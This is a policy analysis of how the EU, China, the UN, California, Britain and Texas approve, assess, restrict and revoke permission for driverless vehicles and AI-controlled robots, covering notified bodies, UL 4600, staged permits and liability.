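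The European Union has had its own rules for approving driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 24, 2026, sets out procedures and technical specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its method is similar to Regulation 185's, with an audit of the maker's safety management, an assessment of the safety concept, tests, and reports on vehicles in service. A national authority grants the approval, which is valid across the EU. Member states keep the right to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so a company with an approved vehicle may still need permission to run a taxi service with it.

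The EU's general law on type approval, Regulation 2018/858, gives member states more power over vehicles approved by another state than the UN agreement does. Each state has a market surveillance authority that checks vehicles already on sale. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the maker to correct the problem, even when the vehicle complies with its approval. If the maker doesn't act, or the risk requires quick action, the state can restrict sales, registration or entry into service, or order a recall. It must notify the Commission and the other states, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. The Commission can also test vehicles, order corrective measures across the EU and fine a company up to €30,000 per vehicle.

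### China's national standard and local permissions

China announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in the summer of 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Standardization Administration approved it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It replaces a recommended standard from 2024. New vehicle types must comply from July 1, 2027, and all types from July 1, 2028. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their operating conditions. It does not cover automated parking.

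The two agencies approved the standard but do not approve each car. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which models may enter the market and has already licensed the first Level 3 models for narrowly defined conditions, according to ResearchInChina's *Global and China Intelligent Vehicle Standard System Construction and Certification Research Report* (2026). From July 2027, new types must at least meet the standard.

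China's delegate told the UN drafters that the national rule builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. Assessors examine the safety case and run conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). The Chinese standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, while the UN texts leave it for later. If a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it must switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Where it stops matters because a robotaxi stoppage has already disrupted traffic in Wuhan.

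In China, a robotaxi company needs the national government's approval for the vehicle and a city's permission to run the service there. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), draft rules for tests and pilot services in the city, divides the local work among three bodies. The industry bureau checks whether the ministry has listed and admitted the vehicle, the transport bureau manages pilot commercial services, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates and handle crashes.

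### Delay, local roads and the maker's documents

The Alliance supported adopting GTR 26 but strongly opposed copying its approval process into American law. The draft set no deadline for a decision, no procedure for resolving disagreements and no appeal. The Alliance argued that no government yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth required, so reviews would be slow and would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes.

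The lack of a deadline is a real weakness, but a legislature could set one. The objection about capacity is harder to answer, but it also applies to the Alliance's own proposal that NHTSA review documents and audit companies without delaying their launches, because the auditors would need much the same expertise. Self-certification doesn't guarantee speed either, as Zoox found while waiting for its exemption. Under prior approval, a shortage of experts keeps vehicles off the road, while under self-certification it weakens supervision of vehicles already in use. Which is worse depends on whether the waiting vehicles are safer than human drivers, which the review is meant to determine.

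To make reviews more predictable, UN officials have written guidance so that authorities in different countries will apply the rules in the same way. Workshops on putting the rules into practice began in October. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That would be about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft. Some countries wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

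Critics also doubt that one approval can account for local roads. American traffic laws vary by state and city, and often call for judgement. The Alliance argues that regulators have no practical way to write a different software version into the rules for each place. They may not need to, because the maker could remain responsible for adapting to local law and the authority could check how it does so. Waymo already varies its releases by service and can limit their use by city. Consumer Reports would go further and keep state and local power over deployment alongside any federal standard. In its 2024 survey, 52% of adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how these vehicles may use local roads, and 21% did not. The European and Chinese arrangements both leave room for this, so "one approval for many countries" does not give full permission.

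The most serious objection to the safety case itself seems to be that the authority depends on the maker's documents. The maker designs most of the tests, chooses the benchmark and writes the argument. Japan has raised a further difficulty with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole task from perception to decision. Even the maker may be unable to explain why such a system braked late, so the authority may have no explanation to check, even if the file is well organised.

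European regulators have seen that vehicles can comply on paper yet behave very differently on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Both American and European authorities had approved the cars. After the scandal, the EU strengthened its powers to test vehicles already on sale.

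Confirmatory tests are the best check in the new UN rules, because they let officials watch the system in situations the maker didn't choose. But the draft global technical regulation left these tests to each country's discretion, and a few days of testing can cover only a small share of the situations a fleet will meet. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case but didn't specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance asked for internal reviewers to qualify if they were sufficiently separate from the people whose work they judged. If they did qualify, the authority could be the first outside the company to examine the safety case.

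## The view that an independent assessor should judge robots and their safety evidence

Supporters of independent assessment want a third party to examine a robot and the evidence for its safety, because the company that makes the robot earns money by launching it and the government may not employ engineers who can judge it. From January 2027, EU law will require third-party assessment for some of the machine-learning functions that protect people near robots.

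The argument about expertise is stronger for robots than for cars, because robots do more varied jobs. A transport ministry can specialise in vehicles, but few ministries could keep specialists in welding arms, hospital delivery carts and humanoids. An assessor that examines person-detection systems from ten makers also learns how such systems tend to fail, which one maker can't learn from its own product. A company can also show its designs to an assessor bound to secrecy without publishing them.

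There may not be enough qualified assessors. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test features such as materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate AI-controlled robots. A laboratory would have to hire from the same small pool of engineers as a ministry, although it could probably pay them more.

### Independent assessment under UL 4600

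UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for judging the safety case of a machine that operates without human supervision. It was written mainly for self-driving vehicles, though its method could also suit mobile robots. Philip Koopman wrote the original draft. The standard lists subjects that a safety case must address, along with common mistakes, and the company may explain why some of these don't apply. It sets no pass mark for driving.

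The company audits its own safety case, and an independent assessor then checks whether the case covers the required subjects and whether the evidence supports the argument. The assessor needs relevant expertise and enough independence from the project to report bad news freely, but may work for the same company if their role is separate enough from the design team.

Koopman argues that designers are badly placed to find what they have overlooked. A team that never thought of a hazard won't write a test for it, and people who have spent years on a design tend to read ambiguous results in its favour. Aviation and other safety-critical industries have long used independent checks, and Koopman sees no reason to exempt self-driving companies.

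This argument is mostly about mistakes, many of which an internal assessor can catch. Like Waymo's internal review, such an assessor does less to counter commercial pressure. A company could follow UL 4600 without any outsider looking at its evidence. A favourable external assessment means only that the safety case meets the standard, and no American authority has to act on an unfavourable one.

### Which robot functions need a notified body

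The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, requires outside assessment of fewer robots than people often assume. It applies from January 20, 2027 to machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU, except cars, which come under separate law. For most machines, the maker does the assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, much as an American carmaker self-certifies.

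The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists only six categories of machinery products that need an outside assessment. Four are conventional products such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover machine learning that performs a safety function, either as a separate component or as a system built into a machine. Perlo and colleagues, however, write as if notified bodies, the EU's designated assessors, tested machines in general.

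A function is a safety function if it protects people from a risk and its failure could increase that risk. Stopping a robot arm when someone comes near is a safety function, but working out how to pick up a box normally isn't, even if similar neural networks do both. The table applies these rules to a warehouse robot. A harmonised standard, which matters in the second row, is a European standard that makers can follow to show they meet the law.

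| Part of the robot | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning system that detects people and stops the robot, and whose behaviour can evolve | A notified body |
| Conventional sensor that detects people | The maker, if a harmonised standard covers all the relevant requirements and the maker follows it; otherwise a notified body |
| Emergency-stop button | The maker |
| AI model that plans how to grasp and carry boxes | The maker, as part of the whole robot |

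When a safety function is built into a machine, the compulsory outside assessment covers only the system that performs that function. The maker of a humanoid robot could therefore need a certificate for the software that detects people but not for the model that moves the arms, even though the arms could hit someone.

The wording may leave a larger gap. It covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and a maker could argue that a neural network doesn't evolve if engineers train it in the laboratory and then freeze it. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI safety functions more generally. If the narrow reading prevails, many robots that rely on machine learning to avoid people won't need assessment by a notified body.

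### What the notified body examines

The maker chooses a notified body and must declare that it has not made the same application to another, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. In a type examination, the body studies the technical file, inspects a sample of the machine and carries out tests. The file contains the maker's risk assessment and test results. For an autonomous robot whose safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes the system's capabilities and limitations, the data behind it, and how the maker developed and validated the system. Alternatively, the body can approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or examine a single machine.

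Some of the legal requirements are written for machines that learn. The maker must consider hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour changes in foreseeable ways. The robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Its software must be able to record safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept available for a year in case an authority asks for it. The rule on tasks is awkward for companies that advertise general-purpose humanoids, because they will have to define what the robot is for.

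If the design falls short, the notified body must refuse the certificate and require corrections. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, and the body can restrict, suspend or withdraw it. Every notified body must provide an appeals procedure for makers. The body also writes an evaluation report, which it may release only with the maker's agreement, except as needed to meet its duties to the authorities that supervise it. A factory buying the robot may therefore see a certificate without learning how narrowly the design passed.

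### What the authorities can order

Market surveillance authorities, which can also act against unsafe cars, have stronger powers. If they have reason to think a robot is dangerous, they evaluate it, and they can demand the source code of its safety software if they need it to check compliance. If the robot breaks the rules, they require the maker to correct it by a deadline that reflects the risk. If the maker doesn't, they can ban or restrict sales, withdraw the robot from the supply chain, or order a recall, which here means getting the robot back from its users.

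Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and every member state has to restrict the product. As with cars, an authority can also act against a robot that meets all the requirements but still endangers people. The Commission can order its own measures too, with immediate effect if the danger is urgent.

These powers apply to products and the companies that supply them. They are useful against a design fault shared by a thousand robots, but using them takes longer than having a supervisor switch off one robot that is behaving strangely. National workplace safety laws separately govern how employers use machines.

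### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have placed a second set of requirements on machine-learning safety functions in machinery. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into the part of the Act that leaves most requirements to product law. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. They will cover areas including data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

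*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, describes the change as a late amendment that long remained contentious. The change should spare makers from following two overlapping laws, but EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that how well it works will depend on what the Commission writes. For up to 18 months after January 2027, notified bodies will be able to apply only the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on machine learning, which are rather general. During that time, makers may use standards written for the AI Act once they are available.

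The new requirements won't bring many more robots under outside assessment, because they apply to "high-risk" AI, which for machinery essentially means the safety functions that already need a notified body. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm's overview, adds that developers of general-purpose AI models have had separate duties since August 2025, and that robots often contain such models. Those duties concern the model and don't require anyone to check whether a particular robot is safe beside a person.

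### Who signs for a working cell

A factory usually buys a robot arm that is not ready to work, and an integrator adds a gripper, sensors, fences and a conveyor to make what engineers call a robot cell. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, divides responsibility between the arm's manufacturer and the integrator.

Part 1 of the 2025 edition requires the robot's maker to assess the robot's hazards, build in safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, and show that these functions are reliable enough. The maker also has to tell the integrator what the robot can do and how long it takes to stop. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity.

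Part 2 is for the integrator, who has to assess the risks again for the actual job, because an arm that is fairly harmless holding a sponge is dangerous holding a blade. The integrator also works out where to put sensors and fences. If an arm needs half a second to stop and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The sensor has to detect them farther away than that, with an allowance for its own delay and for an outstretched hand. If people and the robot share a space, the integrator may also have to limit the force and pressure of any contact. The 2025 edition uses "collaborative" to describe the application rather than the robot, since the same arm can be safe in one cell and unsafe in another.

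ISO 10218 is voluntary, but EU law requires signed declarations, divided in the same way between the arm's maker and the integrator. An arm without a specific application usually counts as partly completed machinery. Its maker signs a declaration of incorporation, which has to state that the arm must not go into service until someone has declared the final machine compliant. The integrator signs the declaration for the final machine and takes responsibility for the cell. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is legally the manufacturer and signs that declaration itself.

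The final signature may therefore come from a small engineering firm that knows the production line well but little about how another company trained the AI model. A notified body's certificate for the person-detection system would help, but the integrator still has to decide whether that system suits this cell, and usually no outsider checks that decision.

Humanoids also lack a finished standard of their own. ISO 10218 was developed around arms bolted to the floor, while a robot that has to balance may fall when it loses power. ISO announced plans for a humanoid standard in May 2025, according to Perlo and colleagues. In September 2026, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, still listed ISO 25785-1, which covers balancing robots on legs or wheels, as a committee draft. ISO's national members normally vote on a later draft before publication. Until the standard is published, an assessor has to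 judge a humanoid against general legal requirements and whatever specifications its maker has chosen, so two competent assessors could reach different conclusions.

### American factories and homes

Freshfields notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and leaves robots to sector regulators. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates robots that count as medical devices. No federal body has to approve how a humanoid robot behaves before it starts work in a warehouse.

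The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not robot makers. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on rules about guarding machines and disconnecting their power during maintenance, and on the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Independent laboratories that OSHA recognises do certify many kinds of electrical equipment for workplaces, but this mainly protects people from shock and fire. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger can urge the employer to remove it, but OSHA needs a federal court order to force the employer to act. California's workplace safety agency can itself prohibit the use of a dangerous machine on the spot.

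American homes have no equivalent of the employer. The Norwegian-American company 1X is already shipping a two-legged home robot called NEO, according to Eide and Holt. Under federal product safety law, a company can sell such a robot without prior approval. It must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Most recalls are voluntary. The commission generally has to hold a hearing before it can force one, though in an emergency it can go to court.

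The difference from Europe is smaller than it appears. Under the Machinery Regulation, an EU maker must write a risk assessment and sign a declaration before selling a home robot, but it needs a notified body only for the same evolving safety functions that require one in a factory. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's electrical or radio rules. Robot vacuum cleaners are clearly excluded, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is.

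### Separating capability from permission

Perlo and colleagues think the existing rules leave three large gaps. Nobody has a suitable process for certifying robots that move freely between homes, shops and schools. Assessors have few reliable tests for such robots. And the rules on monitoring after deployment are vague. For instance, the EU requires that people can always "correct" a machine, but doesn't specify whether that means intervening in real time or sending a software update, or who should do it.

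They suggest compulsory certification before deployment, with stricter tests for riskier uses. Each robot would come with a document describing its training, its safety results and the settings it was designed for, and governments could ban its use outside those settings. They leave open whether a national laboratory or private companies should do the testing. That is a large omission, because the choice decides who pays the assessor and whether the assessor has any legal authority.

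Certifying a robot also does little to establish whether it should do a particular job in a particular building. Eide and Holt base their proposal, Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC), on this distinction between capability and permission. ARC comes from Wybe Labs, the company that wrote two of its three layers. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and its thresholds are suggestions.

The first layer tests the AI model with a safety benchmark from Google DeepMind. In an earlier version of that benchmark, every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints that came with a particular robot body, such as limits on force or reach. Newer models have since replaced those 2025 ones. In the second layer, an independent assessor scores the whole robot on eight abilities, including whether it recognises when it should not act. For example, if a care-home resident asks for insulin,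 the robot should decline and call a nurse.

The third layer permits one robot to do one class of task at one site. The same robot could need little supervision in a warehouse but constant supervision in a care home. Experience in an institution would not count towards permission to work in a private home. A robot that learns on the job would also have a lower limit on its autonomy than one with fixed software, because learning may change its behaviour after the assessment.

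Eide and Holt illustrate this with an invented robot that delivers meals in a care home. It does well on safety but scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so it starts under supervision. To qualify for more autonomy, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows only one intervention in 400 hours. The limit is strict, but meeting it is weak evidence that the robot rarely needs intervention, because even a robot that needed none in 400 hours could plausibly have a true rate three times the limit. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they did not derive the thresholds from data.

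ARC's most useful idea is probably that a robot can lose its permission automatically. A minor injury or a near miss would suspend permission, and an injury that needs treatment would revoke it. But the independent body judges only capability. The site's operator and a named responsible person give permission, and they may want the robot working as much as its maker does. ARC also does not specify who may issue, suspend and revoke its credentials, so there is not yet an institution to enforce the automatic suspension.

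### Who pays, who is liable and who can halt the robot

In Europe the maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, and the European Union tries to limit the pressure this creates. A notified body may not design, sell or use the machines it assesses, or do consulting that conflicts with its independence. Its managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. National authorities supervise the bodies and can withdraw their status, and the European Commission investigates doubts about their competence.

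These rules protect the individual assessor better than the firm, because an engineer who refuses a certificate loses no bonus but the firm may lose a client. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, similarly complains that vendors typically commission AI audits and that these audits produce reports instead of licences. A regulator could assign the assessor and collect the fee from the maker, so that the maker no longer chooses who assesses it, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't provide for this.

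Liability could give the assessor a reason to be strict. A notified body must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, but the maker remains responsible for the product's compliance. National law largely determines whether an injured worker could also recover money from the assessor.

A scandal over breast implants shows how uncertain an assessor's liability can be. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine products, but had to act on signs of a problem. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. In 2021, about a decade after the scandal broke, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV had been negligent. Medical devices have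 different rules from machinery, but an insurer pricing cover for robot assessors would know the case.

Assessors have much less power to stop a robot than to keep it off the market. A notified body can refuse a certificate or withdraw one, and the maker cannot lawfully sell more robots under a withdrawn certificate. A notified body that withdraws a certificate must inform its supervising authority and share relevant information with other notified bodies, but it cannot order a factory to switch off the robots it already has. An assessor under UL 4600 can only report that the safety case falls short. A robot already in use keeps working until its maker, its owner or a public authority decides to stop it.

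## The view that permission should come in stages and stay revocable

Supporters of staged permission would let a company run a few vehicles in a limited area, then add vehicles and roads as its safety record grows. If the record worsens, the authority can cut the service back or end it. California has allowed driverless testing and deployment under permits since 2018, and on April 28, 2026 the state's DMV adopted new rules that set out the stages in detail.

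The case for staged, revocable permission is that no one can know much about a service's safety on its first day. A company about to launch has simulations and test drives, but its cars have not yet driven through the city's winter, parades, burst water mains and power cuts. Neither the company nor the regulator knows how the cars will cope with these. If there is only one decision to make, the regulator must either refuse a service that may well be safe or approve a whole fleet on thin evidence. Starting with a small fleet limits the damage if the approval is a mistake.

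Much of the benefit of starting with a small fleet is that fewer people are injured before somebody recognises a new fault. Suppose, as invented figures, that a fault causes one injury every 300,000 miles, that each car drives 100 miles a day, and that investigators need 30 days to connect the injuries to the fault. In that time, a fleet of 100 cars would drive 300,000 miles and injure about one person, while a fleet of 3,000 would drive 9 million miles and injure about 30.

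Waymo already limits new releases in a similar way, by capping mileage and excluding conditions where its evidence is weak. But Waymo's own executives set those limits and can lift them, whereas under a public permit the company has to persuade someone who does not profit from the expansion.

Staging also makes people on the first streets part of the trial, whether they want to be or not. Supporters can answer that any other arrangement also leads to a first day on public roads, and that theirs at least starts with a trained driver behind the wheel. This answer works well for the first stage but is weaker for the second, when the vehicle runs without that driver.

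### From test driver to paying passenger

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which covers commercial service and use by the public. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, explains that the earlier rules did not require companies to move through these stages gradually. Now a company must drive a minimum distance at each stage. Thirty-six companies had permission to test with a driver in June 2026, and six had permission to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy vehicles with no human driver.

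| Vehicle | Test miles with a driver | Test miles without a driver | Further test miles to widen a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light vehicle, such as a robotaxi | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy vehicle, such as a freight truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Companies must drive these miles on public roads throughout the operational design domain they intend to use, so driving around one business park wouldn't qualify a company for all of San Francisco. For heavy vehicles, companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if the conditions are comparable and they submit the reports California would have required. The 50,000 miles required for light vehicles is a modest distance, which fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover in ten days.

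An applicant for a deployment permit must also describe its safety case, which must cover the five areas listed earlier, from hardware and software faults to day-to-day operation. Covington counts 14 more specific topics that the safety case must address.

California's rules do not tell companies which engineering standard to follow. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used. The department also decided not to ask for all the supporting evidence, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". Officials will therefore read the company's account of its evidence, and may not see the underlying results unless they ask for them. They may consult outside experts, who are bound to secrecy, but the rules don't require them to.

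Applicants also submit their driving record for the previous year. For driverless vehicles, this includes crashes, hard braking and every "immobilisation", when a car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away. The department used to collect reports of disengagements, when a test driver took over or the software switched itself off. It stopped collecting them because test drivers often take over for routine reasons or as a precaution. The change may have another benefit, because a company that must publish every takeover has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

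Finally, the maker adds its own safety certification. It signs the reports in the application under penalty of perjury, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

### How the department decides

The California DMV judges safety for itself rather than relying only on the maker's certification. Under section 228.10 of the adopted rules, the department must approve a complete application if the company's testing has satisfied it that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Under the 2018 version, section 228.08 of the California Code of Regulations, the test was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is close to the phrase federal regulators use for vehicle defects. It is also more realistic, since no car is completely safe, but it leaves the department to decide how much risk is reasonable.

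For a driverless vehicle, the department must notify the public and then wait 30 days before it can approve the application. If it refuses, the company has 60 days to request a hearing.

An approved company may operate only within the limits on its permit. It needs a further approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
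- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

Each change requires an updated safety case and the further test miles in the table. A robotaxi company would apparently have to drive another 25,000 test miles before adding Sunday service, which seems a lot for a schedule change. New driving software is not on the list, a gap discussed in a later section.

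Testing permits need renewal every two years, but a deployment permit lasts until the company gives it up or the department suspends or revokes it. A company therefore has to justify each expansion, but not keeping the permission it already has. The system can work only if officials notice when new evidence counts against a permit.

Until 2026, according to the California State Assembly, companies with deployment permits had no duty to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles crash data, though they sent it anyway, and the department learned of stranded cars only from news reports and social media. It was entitled to more information about test cars than about cars carrying the public. Companies in commercial service must now submit crash reports on the federal timetable. Every quarter they must also report their mileage and any immobilised cars, including how long each car was stuck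 and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

Quarterly reports will often arrive too late for an urgent decision. The department can also demand information about a particular incident, with a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. Police notices of traffic violations are another source of information.

### Why California added a middle option

The old rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, let the department suspend or revoke a deployment permit but not order anything milder. The lack of a milder option became awkward in August 2023. The state had just allowed General Motors' Cruise to run a paid service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine.

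The department could have suspended Cruise, which would have removed all its cars from public service, or left them all on the road. According to the California State Assembly, it instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. If Cruise had refused, officials would have had to choose between the original two options, and a company that doubts they will shut down a whole service has less reason to cooperate. By June 2026 the department had taken formal action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. That may partly reflect good behaviour, but it is also consistent with officials being reluctant to use such a blunt power.

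Under section 228.22, the department can now impose an operational restriction instead, such as a smaller fleet or area, shorter hours, or a test driver or support worker on board.

Restrictions are most useful when a fault occurs only in known conditions. If cars mishandle fog, officials can keep them off the road in fog and let them run otherwise. If the fault could appear anywhere, a smaller fleet has the same limitation as Waymo's mileage caps, and a full suspension still makes more sense if the fault is serious.

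### Notice, immediate orders and hearings

The department can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit either after 30 days' notice or immediately. The two routes give the company different rights.

| | Order with notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grounds | Breaking the rules, submitting misleading information, failing to answer the department's questions | An imminent hazard, misrepresenting the system's safety, deploying undisclosed functions, an open recall of the driving system |
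| When it takes effect | After 30 days | At once |
| Deadline to request a hearing | 10 days, if the company wants one before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| Timing of the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Position in the meantime | If the department has not held the hearing and decided in time, the order is put on hold | The order stays in force |

When the department gives notice, the public bears the risk of delay, because the cars keep running until the process ends. After an immediate order, delay hurts the company instead, because its cars stay parked while it waits for a hearing. If it requests one on the fifth day, it may wait until the 26th. At a hearing on a suspension, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. This seems a reasonable way to treat an imminent hazard, since the company would lose about a month's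 business from a mistaken order, while a mistaken delay could kill someone. It would be harder to defend for a minor breach, which is presumably why minor breaches go through the slower notice process.

One clause lets the department act, with notice, against an "unreasonable risk" not covered by the other grounds. The clause is in the article on deployment but refers to the company's "testing" of autonomous vehicles. If the department used it to suspend a commercial service, the company's lawyers would probably argue that it doesn't apply. The clause on imminent hazards does refer to deployment, so the uncertainty mainly affects dangers that are serious but less urgent. Covington reads the power as covering both testing and deployment, which is probably what the department intended. The department can also rely on a broader clause if it only wants to impose a restriction.

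To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The California DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. Manufacturers had complained that the draft rules gave them no clear way to resume service after a fix, and the department changed the text in response. A clear way to resume service may help safety as well as business, because officials can act earlier if they know that an order won't ruin the company.

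### The Public Utilities Commission's separate permission

A company with a DMV permit may put driverless cars on the road. It also needs authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for rides. The commission licenses robotaxi companies as charter carriers and reviews their passenger safety plans, which explain, for example, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach the company during a trip, what the company will do if someone threatens a rider, and how these measures will work for disabled passengers.

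The commission leaves driving safety to the DMV but requires companies to hold a valid DMV permit, so a company must also stop its paid driverless rides if the DMV suspends that permit. If the commission suspends its own authorisation, the company loses its passenger business but keeps the DMV's permission to drive.

Waymo's latest expansion shows how long two approvals can take. The DMV approved new areas in Northern and Southern California, along with the Ojai vehicle, on November 21, 2025. Waymo submitted its revised passenger plan on January 28, 2026, and staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved it on August 14, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The staff had taken about six weeks to review an expansion in 2024 and eight weeks to review one in 2025, but this time they took more than six months. Part of the delay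 came from sensible questions that the staff asked in May but could have asked in February, about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions.

San Diego's transit agency objected to the expansion because it feared that stalled Waymo cars would block its buses and trolley tracks. It pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that had left Waymo cars stopped in the street. The commission's staff replied that they could consider only the passenger plan and that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. That follows from the division of powers, but the DMV had approved the expansion more than two months before Waymo filed the plan. Objectors who raise safety concerns with the commission may therefore find that the DMV has already decided.

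*Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow but welcomes the decision that brings Waymo's area to 18 counties.

### Britain's authorisations and permits

Britain is introducing revocable permission through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle for self-driving if it can travel safely and legally, with nobody monitoring it, in specified places and circumstances. The government must also write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

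In Britain, each authorisation names a company that remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. California places most of these duties on a single permit holder. Dividing the duties, as Britain does, suits a service in which one company develops the driving system and another runs the fleet, although each might blame the other after a remote assistant makes a mistake.

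Under section 8, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for instance if the vehicle no longer meets the legal test for self-driving. A variation could narrow the places or conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, much like a Californian restriction. The company normally receives notice and a chance to respond, and it can appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal gives it a more independent hearing than it would get in California, where the director or an employee of the DMV conducts the hearing.

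Most of this is not yet in operation. The government needs further regulations before it can authorise vehicles or license operators, and it has been aiming for the second half of 2027. Until then, the transport secretary has no authorisations to suspend under section 8.

The rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since May 15, 2026. A permit specifies the area, the vehicles and any conditions, and can last up to five years. It exempts the service from the usual taxi and bus licensing laws, though a taxi-like service also needs local consent. Before granting a permit, ministers must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially.

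These British permits can cover vehicles still on trial, so Britain can license a pilot taxi service before it has a system for authorising the vehicle's driving. California approves the driving first and then the passenger service. Until Britain has such a system, the safety of a pilot depends on existing vehicle and traffic law and on the conditions ministers attach to the permit. One advantage of the British permit over California's is that it expires, so officials have to review the service even if nothing has gone badly enough to prompt a suspension.

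### Texas's authorisation

Texas requires much less in advance and largely leaves out the stages, though it can still revoke permission. Under a 2025 law, which the state began enforcing in May 2026, a company needs authorisation from the Texas DMV to run driverless vehicles commercially. To get it, the company mainly has to state that its vehicles are insured, record data, can obey traffic law, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The law requires no minimum number of test miles and no safety case. The department can restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

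### Unclear standards, compliance costs and wide discretion

Covington points out that California's rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Neither a company nor the people who live along its routes can tell in advance whether, say, one injury crash per million miles would be acceptable. The department could reply that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, as Waymo's researchers say about their own targets. Britain's comparison with a careful and competent driver provides a reference point but no number.

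Publishing the department's reasons each time it grants a permit might help more than a definition, because later applicants could see what had been enough for approval. The rules require written notice of a refusal but no public explanation of an approval.

Companies also object to the cost. The application fee is only $3,275, but every change on the list of seven brings more test miles and paperwork, and Covington warns manufacturers to allow for this when they plan changes. The requirements are hardest on small companies. A start-up with ten trucks that each drive 400 miles a day would need 250 days to complete the million test miles required for a heavy vehicle, while a large company could finish sooner by adding trucks.

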